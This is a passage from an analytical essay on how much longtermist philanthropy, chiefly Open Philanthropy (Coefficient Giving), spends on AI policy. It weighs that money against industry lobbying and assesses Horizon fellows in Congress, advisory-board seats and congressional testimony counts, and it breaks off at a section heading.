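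The public listings of the two Coefficient Giving funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks total roughly $400 million for 2025. About $240 million of that went to work other than technical research, including training programs, career advice and other field-building, so policy work probably received much less than $240 million from the listed grants. The organization doesn't publish every grant, so $240 million is only an approximate ceiling on its policy funding.

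*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it through GiveWell. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) put the GiveWell share at $1 billion and announced that GiveWell's total would reach $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. The other half of the 2026 money covers AI, biosecurity, farm animals, housing, scientific research and economic growth. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time building organizations that could absorb more money later.

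Older totals can change meaning as people repeat them. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong which found that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or 12% of its $2.8 billion total. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, describes the same $336 million as money for alignment research, meaning technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the sum includes CSET's two grants, more than a quarter of it went to a policy think tank that does no alignment research.

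### The "$1 billion" figure

Sacks's charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured distrust of AI relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion. She explained where it came from in a post on X, copied in *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries of public data had put spending on existential risk from AI at $500 million and $883 million, but neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. She added that amount to each and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she summed up as "over $1 Billion".

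The institute's money makes up 57% of the lower total. Almost all of it came from Buterin, who gave the institute cryptocurrency in 2021. Adding it to lists of grants mixes money received with money spent, and an institute with $665 million can keep much of it for years. Some of the money has paid for policy work, since the institute campaigns in its own name, but the post has no breakdown. Weiss-Blatt also gave no years for the three amounts, so nobody can turn the total into an annual rate and compare it with what others spend.

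The $1 billion figure also doesn't separate policy from other spending. Roytburg described it as money for studying or mitigating existential risk, which includes technical research in university laboratories. The grants to CSET, RAND and the smaller policy groups in the table come to about a ninth of Weiss-Blatt's lower total. The true share must be higher because the table is incomplete, but policy would make up half the total only if the policy spending missing from the table were more than three times the amount in it. Sacks treated all of the money as "propaganda money" aimed at the public.

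The network that Weiss-Blatt mapped also includes more entries than any funding rule would. It has hundreds, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which Adelstein told Roytburg share similar language without necessarily coordinating. Weiss-Blatt considers the movement top-down, and the concentration of its funding supports her view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a more relevant estimate, that hundreds of millions of dollars were spent over the past decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, though some of that money paid for researchers who went to work inside AI companies.

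A later claim is larger but less well supported. According to a Bull Moose Project study reported by the New York Post, a network centered on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's article deceptive. The $5.9 billion is suspiciously close to the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given to all causes, including malaria and animal welfare, by September 2026. The study's narrower figure of $611 million in donations combines gifts to candidates, AI safety organizations and political groups that don't disclose their donors.

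Weiss-Blatt has an argument for counting the malaria money too. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she contends that effective altruists used global poverty to recruit people and then steered them toward extinction risk. She quotes several of them saying so, including a 2015 remark that existential risk should not be the movement's public face. The quotations are good evidence of how some early members thought about recruitment, but grants for bed nets are still not spending on AI policy. A funder that saw global health only as advertising would also have little reason to commit $4.5 billion to it over three years.

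### Industry money

AI companies also pay to influence AI policy, and federal law makes them report some of this spending. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) note in *Does Money Buy Power?* that the Lobbying Disclosure Act leaves out testimony at hearings, formal comments to agencies and campaigns that ask citizens to contact Congress. On the issues they studied, companies reported spending an average of about $1 million each on lobbying, and citizen groups reported less than a fifth of that.

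This makes a direct comparison misleading. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant, at $5.8 million a year, is several times what the average company in that study reported, but it pays for research, salaries and rent, hardly any of which would legally count as lobbying. A company's report omits its own policy researchers and public relations staff, so the comparison sets the movement's total spending against a fraction of the industry's.

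Election money is easier to compare. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, launched with $100 million, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which supports strict rules. The $100 million is slightly more than CSET received in its two grants combined, and industry backers raised it for a single election cycle. However, the launch figure measures commitments, and the committee may raise or spend a different amount.

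The Public First network, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules, is harder to classify as industry or movement. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The gift is industry money because he runs Anthropic, an AI company. But he is also Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and Open Philanthropy's grantees support the same cause. Counting the gift only as industry money makes the movement look smaller and the industry look divided, while counting it only as movement money makes the industry look more united than it is. Because the gift belongs in both categories, Anthropic's money should be reported separately.

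That category could soon be larger than the others. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the price of the company's share offering, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If a thousandth of that went to AI policy, it would exceed the two CSET grants. Much of the money will go to other causes or take years to arrive, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Still, Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Critics on the right are blunter, as in Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, whose headline puts "independent" in quotation marks.

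### Why dollars don't convert into influence

Leech and colleagues wanted to know whether richer groups get the policies they want. They studied 98 issues named by randomly chosen lobbyists, conducted more than 300 interviews and collected data on over 1,200 organizations. They measured resources including lobbying spending, campaign contributions, staff and friends in government. They scored whether each group got all, some or none of what it wanted by the end of that Congress, and again two years later.

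None of the measures had a correlation of even 0.10 with a group's success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Richer businesses did slightly better than poorer ones, and groups with more members did slightly worse than those with fewer. Since allies win or lose together, the researchers also pooled the resources of everyone on the same side of an issue. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. Only the number of allies at the middle levels of government had a statistically significant link to a side's success.

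One case involved a 3% tax on phone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Phone companies and nearly 100 other groups, including consumer organizations, wanted to abolish it. They had money, a former White House counsel to lobby for them, and no organized opponents. Only two members of the House voted against the repeal bill in 2000. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the session ran out, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

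The researchers give two main reasons for the weak correlations. Wealthy companies often ally with poor citizen groups, which have public sympathy that the companies lack, so money isn't concentrated on one side. Groups also decide how much to spend based on their chances of success and what their opponents are doing, so the correlations can't show how much money helps.

Suppose a group cares about ten bills with a 60% chance of passing and ten with a 30% chance. It spends $1 million on each of the unlikely ones and raises their chances to 60%. It should win about six in each set, so a researcher would find no relationship between spending and success, although the money produced about three extra laws. If the group instead spent the money on the likely bills without changing their chances, it should win about six of those and three of the others, and the researcher would credit the spending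 with a 30-point advantage.

Grants to think tanks are even harder to interpret this way. Coefficient Giving looks for neglected causes, where early money may achieve more because nobody has organized against it. Berger says in his 2025 letter that some small grants made it the biggest funder of the movement to allow more housing, which has since won major laws in New York and California. By that reasoning, a dollar for AI policy in 2019 may have achieved more than a dollar in 2026, when opponents had a $100 million super PAC.

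Some of the early money also funded research into which policies to seek. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no settled list of the policies it wanted. It was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. This research may shape later policy requests, but in the year of the grant there is no request to compare with a law.

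The funder's favorite example is from nuclear policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported a study by Ash Carter and others of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect". The law they sponsored paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. The return on the research grant may be smaller than it looks, because Carter's own account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, adds that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he arrived.

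## Fellows, secondments and appointments in government

Donors can also pay for people who work inside government, where staff see drafts that outside researchers don't. A nonprofit can pay the salary of a fellow in a senator's office, and a university can lend an employee to a federal agency. Governments also hire people outright from organizations that a donor has supported. All of these placements give access, but what the donor pays for varies widely, from a fellow's salary to support for an official's former employer.

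### Who pays the salary

A fellowship program recruits people, trains them and introduces them to offices that might want them. The host office gets a full-time worker for free. When Open Philanthropy started such a program in 2021, it planned to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending on what the host office required.

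Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university employee can go on loan to a federal agency for up to two years, and the agency can extend the loan by two more. The employee stays on the university's payroll, and the agency reimburses the university for all, part or none of the salary. State and local governments, and nonprofits that the federal government has certified, can lend staff in the same way.

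Suppose a university think tank pays a scholar $150,000 a year from a donor's grant and lends her to an agency. If the agency reimburses her full salary, the donor pays nothing while she is there. If it reimburses 60%, the grant still covers $60,000 a year. A list of scholars on loan therefore shows how much a donor is subsidizing the government only if it includes the reimbursement rates.

The Act's definition of a federal agency covers executive departments and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not list the offices of individual members of Congress. Fellows in those offices work under House and Senate rules, although *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both cite the Act as the authority for nonprofits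 to pay fellows in Congress.

A federal criminal conflict-of-interest law bars executive branch officials, including scholars on loan from universities, from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. Because the university is the scholars' employer, the law doesn't cover the finances of the university's donors. It doesn't apply to congressional staff.

### How Horizon grew

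The Horizon Institute for Public Service began as Open Philanthropy's own fellowship, which Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate because the founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had no legal entity. Zwetsloot is a political scientist who had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor and then helped launch CSET. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that CSET had often found it safer to hire policy people and teach them about AI than to hire technical people with no policy experience. He knew of few programs that could train technical people in policy.

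In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first 15 fellows, about $191,000 per fellow, including the program's other costs. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks and similar organizations, such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Three went to federal agencies and two to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, and its cohorts grew. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35 for that year, according to a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The cohorts of 2023 to 2025 must therefore have averaged about 22. The advertisement also gives a total of more than 100, which probably includes the 35 in training. Horizon has since sought applicants for a 2027 cohort,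 which Binghamton University advertised to its students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Fellows spend about ten weeks in part-time training and then interview with possible hosts. Zwetsloot said that fellows and hosts decide together what the fellows work on, and that a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough that technical people could afford to come, but low enough to put off anyone who wouldn't later work for a government salary.

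Open Philanthropy's money remained important after the separation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million (39%) from Good Ventures. An organization counts as mainly longtermist-funded if more than half its income comes from longtermist funders, so Horizon's classification depends on the other ten funders. The Examiner reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has contributed millions more, but the foundation passes on money for many wealthy people, so its name on a filing doesn't identify the donor.

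Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. He told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

### Where the fellows worked

By October 2023 the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

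The Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Those 15 are under a fifth of the 80 or more fellows Horizon had placed by early 2026. Even if all 15 had served at once, they would have equaled less than 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress. But few offices write AI bills, and all three of Schumer's lieutenants had a fellow. That is more relevant to the charge of capture than the overall percentages, provided the fellows worked on the bills.

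The offices mostly described supporting roles:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that his AI fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy.
- Young's said that his fellow had little involvement in AI policy and was focused on a biotechnology commission on which Young served.
- An aide at Senate Commerce said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and research.
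- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff to advance the committee's priorities.
- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't respond.

Senate offices have reason to play down a fellow's role, since senators don't want to seem to have let a billionaire-funded outsider write a bill. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* described a larger role in a call for applicants, which listed drafting legislation, educating members and building coalitions among the duties of congressional fellows. Two fellows attended the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023. The offices' and the program's accounts can both be true, because a junior aide can draft a bill exactly as a senior aide instructs, but neither shows how often the fellows' own ideas got into the text.

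Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote in Fortune that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Her evidence was Politico's article, which established that the fellows were present and had some part in legislative work but did not identify a provision that any of them changed.

Later reporting focused more on specific policies. The Examiner found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped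 shape the bill.

Banks may have needed no persuading, because he had sat on the House's select committee on China, which favored tighter controls. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, but Congress left it out of the final act. The bill therefore did not change the law, whatever the fellow contributed to it.

### Whether Horizon selects for belief

Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows hold diverse views about them. Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that welcomed applicants who were interested, as the funder was, in catastrophic risks and the long-run effects of technology. It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

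The first call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among the main selection criteria, ahead of aptitude for policy work and relevant expertise. Applicants had to explain how their plans fitted the funder's goals, according to Technology Policy Fellowship, the forum account that answered their questions. In *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organizers said they were "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared the funder's focus, and presented this as a difference from other programs.

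Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that the funder took no active role in screening, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. Zwetsloot also says that he ran the project independently. If both are right, Horizon's future founders chose the first 15 fellows under a published criterion that favored longtermists. Zwetsloot's denial may still be accurate for Horizon's later cohorts, which make up more than four fifths of the fellows placed by early 2026.

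Applicants may also be interested in a risk without believing it is serious. A biologist, for example, may apply because she thinks people exaggerate the danger of engineered pandemics. According to the Examiner, some fellows have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation, and a source who knew the fellows socially said some were skeptical of effective altruism.

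Even without any screening, fellows could share their funder's views because of who applies. Horizon advertised its 2026 fellowship on effective altruism's main online forum, where many readers already worry about AI. A survey that asked fellows, rejected applicants and fellows from rival programs the same questions could separate the effect of selection from that of recruitment. Without such a survey, critics and defenders both rely on individual cases.

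### The objection to outside pay

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on their funder's own issues, whatever the fellows' beliefs, and he included educating lawmakers as well as drafting legislation. David Skaggs, the former congressman who wanted full disclosure, asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that appeared independent.

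Skaggs's comparison is strongest on disclosure, since a senator might well treat advice on Israel differently if she knew that AIPAC had paid for it. It is weaker on motive, because AIPAC's policy aims are well known, whereas a Horizon fellow may disagree with Open Philanthropy, and the hosts say they direct the work. Stretton's rule would cover the fellow whatever the fellow thinks, because it depends on the donor's interests.

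Zwetsloot defends his program by arguing that Congress lacks the staff to understand the technology and, without fellows, would depend on company lobbyists. He would prefer permanent government experts and hopes that programs like his will become unnecessary. Offices are short enough of this expertise that they compete for fellows. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that TechCongress, an older fellowship program, had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. In 2019, 100 offices had been interested in the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

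Without its Horizon fellow, an office might get a fellow from another program, who could know as much about AI but have different views about its dangers. Horizon's influence would then be the difference between what the two fellows did. If the office got nobody, it might rely on lobbyists instead.

### Rival programs

TechCongress placed a cohort of 15 technologists with members and committees of Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The Examiner counted the same number for Horizon in members' offices over several years. TechCongress fellows also advise on AI and export controls. Horizon's 2026 cohort is larger, with 35 fellows, but Horizon also sends people to agencies and think tanks.

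The AAAS has placed scientists in government for decades. In 2023 it added six fellows to work on AI in Congress, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Stretton's principle applies at least as strongly to these fellows, since AI legislation would directly affect the companies' profits. The AAAS is an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon is between Open Philanthropy and its fellows. Anyone who accepts the intermediary as a safeguard in one case but not the other should explain the difference.

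Eric Schmidt's network had a larger presence in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen of the office's roughly 140 staff were Schmidt's associates. His charity had also indirectly paid the salaries of two employees there. However, "associate" is a loose category, and a similarly loose count of people with ties to Open Philanthropy would also be higher than a count of fellows.

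### Appointments and advisory boards

Governments also appoint people from longtermist-funded organizations and pay them as ordinary officials. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Ben Buchanan, one of its researchers, both joined the Biden White House, where their work included chip policy. Matheny later ran RAND and served for a time on Horizon's advisory board.

Official membership lists make it possible to count such people on advisory boards. The table covers five bodies, using their membership as first announced. The strict count includes members who came from organizations supported mainly by longtermist funders, treating CSET as one. The loose count adds people from Anthropic.

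| Body | All members | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI (formed 2018) | 15 | 1 (Matheny) | 1 |
| US National AI Advisory Committee (2022) | 27 | 0 | 1 (Jack Clark) |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, external advisory board (2023) | 7 | 1 (Paul Christiano) | 1 |
| US AI Safety Institute, leadership team (2024) | 7 | 1 (Christiano) | 1 |
| US AI Safety and Security Board (2024) | 22 | 0 | 1 (Dario Amodei) |
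| Total seats | 78 | 3 | 5 |

The strict count is about 4% of the seats and the loose count about 6%. Including everyone whose organization had received an Open Philanthropy grant would raise the share. Yoshua Bengio sat on the British board, and his research institute in Montreal had received a grant in 2017, but he had shared the Turing Award and would have been an obvious choice without the grant. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had also received a grant, was on the 2024 board.

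Some posts give their holders much more influence than others. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supported, and later became the American institute's head of AI safety. He was one of seven leaders there, but he was in charge of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. A member of a 27-person committee that writes recommendations has far less control over what an agency does.

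The equivalent share of the institutes' staff is unknown. Politico claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but did not count them or the other officials involved. A fair count would list all technical staff, their previous employers and those employers' funders. It would also need a rule for people with mixed careers. Jade Leung, for example, who became the British institute's chief technology officer, helped to found GovAI but came to the government from OpenAI.

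### Later careers

A fellowship may matter most after it ends. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that much of the value of such programs came from moving fellows into careers that included time in the US government. Lisa Einstein, one of the first 15 fellows, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which made her its first chief AI officer in 2024.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 people at that point. By January 2026, Horizon claimed only that "a large majority" had stayed.

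Neither figure measures the fellowship's effect, because Horizon selects people who want these careers, and many might have entered them anyway. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but the assessors thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more convincing, since the two groups probably had similar ambitions and qualifications.

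### From a placement to a changed policy

Placement records show where fellows worked and for how long. To show influence, a researcher needs evidence that an office acted differently because of a fellow, and the most direct source is the fellow's drafts. If a draft introduced a rule that the office had not considered before, and the rule survived into the bill, the fellow probably affected the text, but if a senator they worked for had asked for the rule in a speech the year before, the fellow probably just wrote it down.

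Such drafts are hard to get. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and agencies can often withhold documents that record their internal deliberations. Interviews can help, though fellows and offices both have reason to claim credit.

Another approach is to compare how support for a policy changes in offices with and without fellows. Suppose 15 offices host fellows and 15 similar offices don't. In each group, five offices initially support mandatory testing of AI models. A year later, nine of the hosts and seven of the others support it. Support grew by four offices among the hosts and two among the others, so the estimated effect of the fellows is two additional supporting offices. This assumes that without fellows, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

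Because offices compete for fellows, those that tried to get one and failed could be a good comparison group. They presumably had a similar need for technical help. But fellows who care about AI risk and have several offers may choose senators who already share that concern, so the researcher would have to match the offices on their earlier votes, bills and statements.

With only 15 hosts, chance is also a serious problem, because two senators who changed their minds after a news story could produce the whole estimated effect. Researchers could get a larger sample by pooling the fellows from Horizon, TechCongress and the AAAS. They could then test whether offices with Horizon fellows moved toward Open Philanthropy's concerns more than offices with fellows from the other two programs.

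## Congressional testimony and the policy agenda

Testimony is the easiest kind of access to count because committees publish the name, employer and statement of almost everyone who testifies, while a fellow's drafts usually stay in an office's files. The same records help test Raji's 2023 complaint that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from the harms AI already causes.

### How to count testimony

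A researcher first decides which hearings are about AI and lists everyone who testified at them. She then assigns each witness's employer to one of the three funding tiers used for grants and divides the number of witnesses in each tier by the total number of witnesses.

Each step can change the answer. If the researcher counts only hearings with AI in the title, the list will be short and most witnesses will know the subject. Counting every hearing at which AI came up will add sessions on farming or banking whose witnesses barely mentioned it, and the funded share will probably fall. The researcher must also choose whether to count people or appearances. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified about AI to two Senate panels in March and April 2023, so he would count as one person or two appearances.

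The funded share of witnesses also depends on whether federal officials are counted. If 100 people testify, of whom five work for funded organizations and 25 are federal officials, the funded share is 5% of all witnesses but 6.7% of those from outside the federal government. The first figure describes what the committees heard, and the second describes how funded groups fared in competition with companies, unions and universities.

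### Who usually testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, provides a base rate for congressional testimony. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018, about ten per hearing, and sorts them by employer into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25% of witnesses, corporations and trade associations together 15%, think tanks and universities together 8.5%, and other nonprofits 7.5%. The types don't identify funders, so CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would fall into the same type.

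A committee's chair has the final say over who testifies. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Committee staff look for candidates, so a fellow placed on the staff could suggest some. If that happened, counting both placements and testimony would count the same influence twice.

Ban and colleagues found that the mix of witnesses depends on what the majority wants from a hearing. Among House hearings on legislation, they compared those that considered a specific bill with those that didn't. When there was no bill, committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations, who could inform them about a subject. When there was a bill, they invited more witnesses overall, and more of them came from unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support it.

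When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3%. Committees seem to have replaced the other party's officials with outside experts. The share from think tanks and universities did not clearly depend on which party held the House, although Democratic majorities invited more unions and fewer trade associations.

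Both conditions applied to AI in 2023. Republicans held the House under a Democratic president, and most AI hearings were exploratory because Congress had few AI bills close to a vote. The share of think tank witnesses at those hearings would therefore be expected to exceed the long-run average of 8.5%, even without philanthropic funding. This makes the average for all hearings since 1960 too low a baseline for judging CSET's appearances in 2023.

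The study is also relevant to Zwetsloot's argument that Congress needs fellows because it lacks expert staff. In 1995 Republican leaders closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science. The two committees that had used it most then cut the share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities by at least 24% compared with other committees. The researchers suggest that a committee needs knowledgeable staff to find good expert witnesses. If so, an AI fellow may affect whom a committee hears as well as what it drafts.

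### Counts of AI witnesses since 2023

Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) counted almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives at nine hearings and three Senate briefings between May and early August 2023. It did not sort them by funder. It named Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, who testified in June, and mentioned executives from OpenAI, IBM, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face. If Murdick was the only one from an organization funded mainly by longtermist donors, such organizations accounted for about 2% of the total.

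Murdick's views also complicate the charge of capture. Bloomberg Law quoted him among people who worried that the United States might lose its technological lead if it licensed AI companies or created an agency to write rules for them. Murdick headed Open Philanthropy's largest policy grantee, yet he too appears to have had doubts about licensing, the proposal that had alarmed Raji.

An exact count is possible for a smaller set of hearings, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, who favored licensing, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies these hearings and classifies the witnesses by sector, such as academia or the tech industry. The table classifies them by funding, adding one group at a time.

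| Who counts | Witnesses added | Running total | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly funded organizations | Helen Toner (CSET) | 1 | 5% |
| Research centers that received grants | Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | 3 | 14% |
| OpenAI, for its 2017 grant | Sam Altman | 4 | 19% |
| Firms linked only through people | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 5 | 24% |

The second row includes Russell because Open Philanthropy helped start the AI safety center he leads at Berkeley. The row leaves out professors whose universities received grants for other people's work.

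The loosest definition gives a share five times as large as the strictest, so a critic and a defender could quote different, accurate numbers for the same 21 witnesses. The shares also depend on which hearings are counted. One of the six was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, and none of the five people in the table testified at either. Excluding those two hearings leaves 13 witnesses and raises the shares to between 8% and 38%.

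Nobody from RAND testified at the six hearings. To test how including RAND affects the result, we can add a March 2023 Senate Homeland Security hearing where RAND's Matheny was one of three witnesses. Of the 24 witnesses at the seven hearings, three (13%) came from mainly funded organizations or supported research centers. Counting RAND as partly funded raises this to four (17%). But we added this hearing only because Matheny testified, so the 17% doesn't measure how often RAND testified in general. An unbiased count would require choosing the hearings before looking at the witness lists.

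The other two witnesses in March were Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who criticized Open Philanthropy's network in Politico that October.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In the fall of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened nine mostly closed sessions on AI, called Insight Forums. Fortune (2023) put the number of guests at 165. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024, reports that more than 150 experts took part. The difference may come from people who attended more than once.

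The forums had no formal witnesses or votes, and Axios (2023) predicted before the first one that any substantive work would happen among committee staff. Counting the guests is still useful, because the senators who organized the forums tried to cover the whole subject and chose guests for balance. They wanted AI developers and users, hardware and software suppliers, researchers, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders at each session.

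Not every session achieved this. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* judged the national security session perhaps the least balanced. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil society groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one from a union, while the rest came largely from technology and defense companies. The session included few of the people critics of longtermism wanted senators to hear from, but the seats had gone mainly to industry rather than to longtermist groups.

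Longtermist-funded groups also had few seats. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was one of 21 guests at the forum on innovation. The others included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, according to VentureBeat. The eighth forum, on alignment and catastrophic risk, included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET. Bengio, Russell and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attended.

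That makes three of the 165 guests (2%) from mainly longtermist-funded groups, five (3%) if Bengio and Russell are included, and six (4%) if Kaplan is too. These counts are minimums because the guest lists give employers, not funders, and a complete count would require tracing the funding of every guest's organization. For the share from mainly longtermist-funded groups to reach 10%, 17 guests would have to qualify.

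Five of the six guests attended the same forum, which covered the risks they study. Their average share across all nine sessions makes them look marginal, but they were a sizable part of the discussion on the subject their funders care about most.

### What an invitation measures

Testimony can affect legislation. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research finding that information aired at hearings had changed the content of bills. But committees choose their witnesses, so a count of witnesses also reflects what committee leaders wanted to hear.

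In March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help." Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that three of its four witnesses came from industry, and that the chair, Ted Budd, wanted to move the debate away from doomsday scenarios. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, called for more federal support for research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted formal safety standards, made its case in written comments instead. The witness list is not evidence that longtermist-funded groups had become less persuasive since 2023, because Republicans now controlled the Senate and wanted a different hearing.

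Classifying witnesses by employer can be misleading, as Helen Toner's September 2024 testimony shows. The table counts her as a CSET witness, and she had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. But the hearing was titled "Insiders' Perspectives," and Toner had been on OpenAI's board when it fired Altman in November 2023, so the senators would have had reason to invite her wherever she worked.

The case that critics cite most often is harder to interpret. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, testified about AI's dangers to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Mitt Romney of Utah, its senior Republican, responded that he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it. The following April, Romney joined three other senators in proposing federal oversight of the most powerful models to prevent biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Alstott's testimony may have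 prompted Romney to act, but the timing alone does not establish that.

However, a subcommittee that studies emerging threats will naturally invite people who can describe some. Romney also helped lead it, and his remark sounds more like a settled opinion than a change of mind. If senators invite only witnesses they agree with, the transcript will show them agreeing about a danger even though the testimony persuaded nobody. To credit Alstott, a researcher would need to find that Romney was less worried before the hearing, and that no briefing or news story in between could explain the change. There is more specific evidence for RAND's later role in Biden's executive order.

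### Testing the displacement claim

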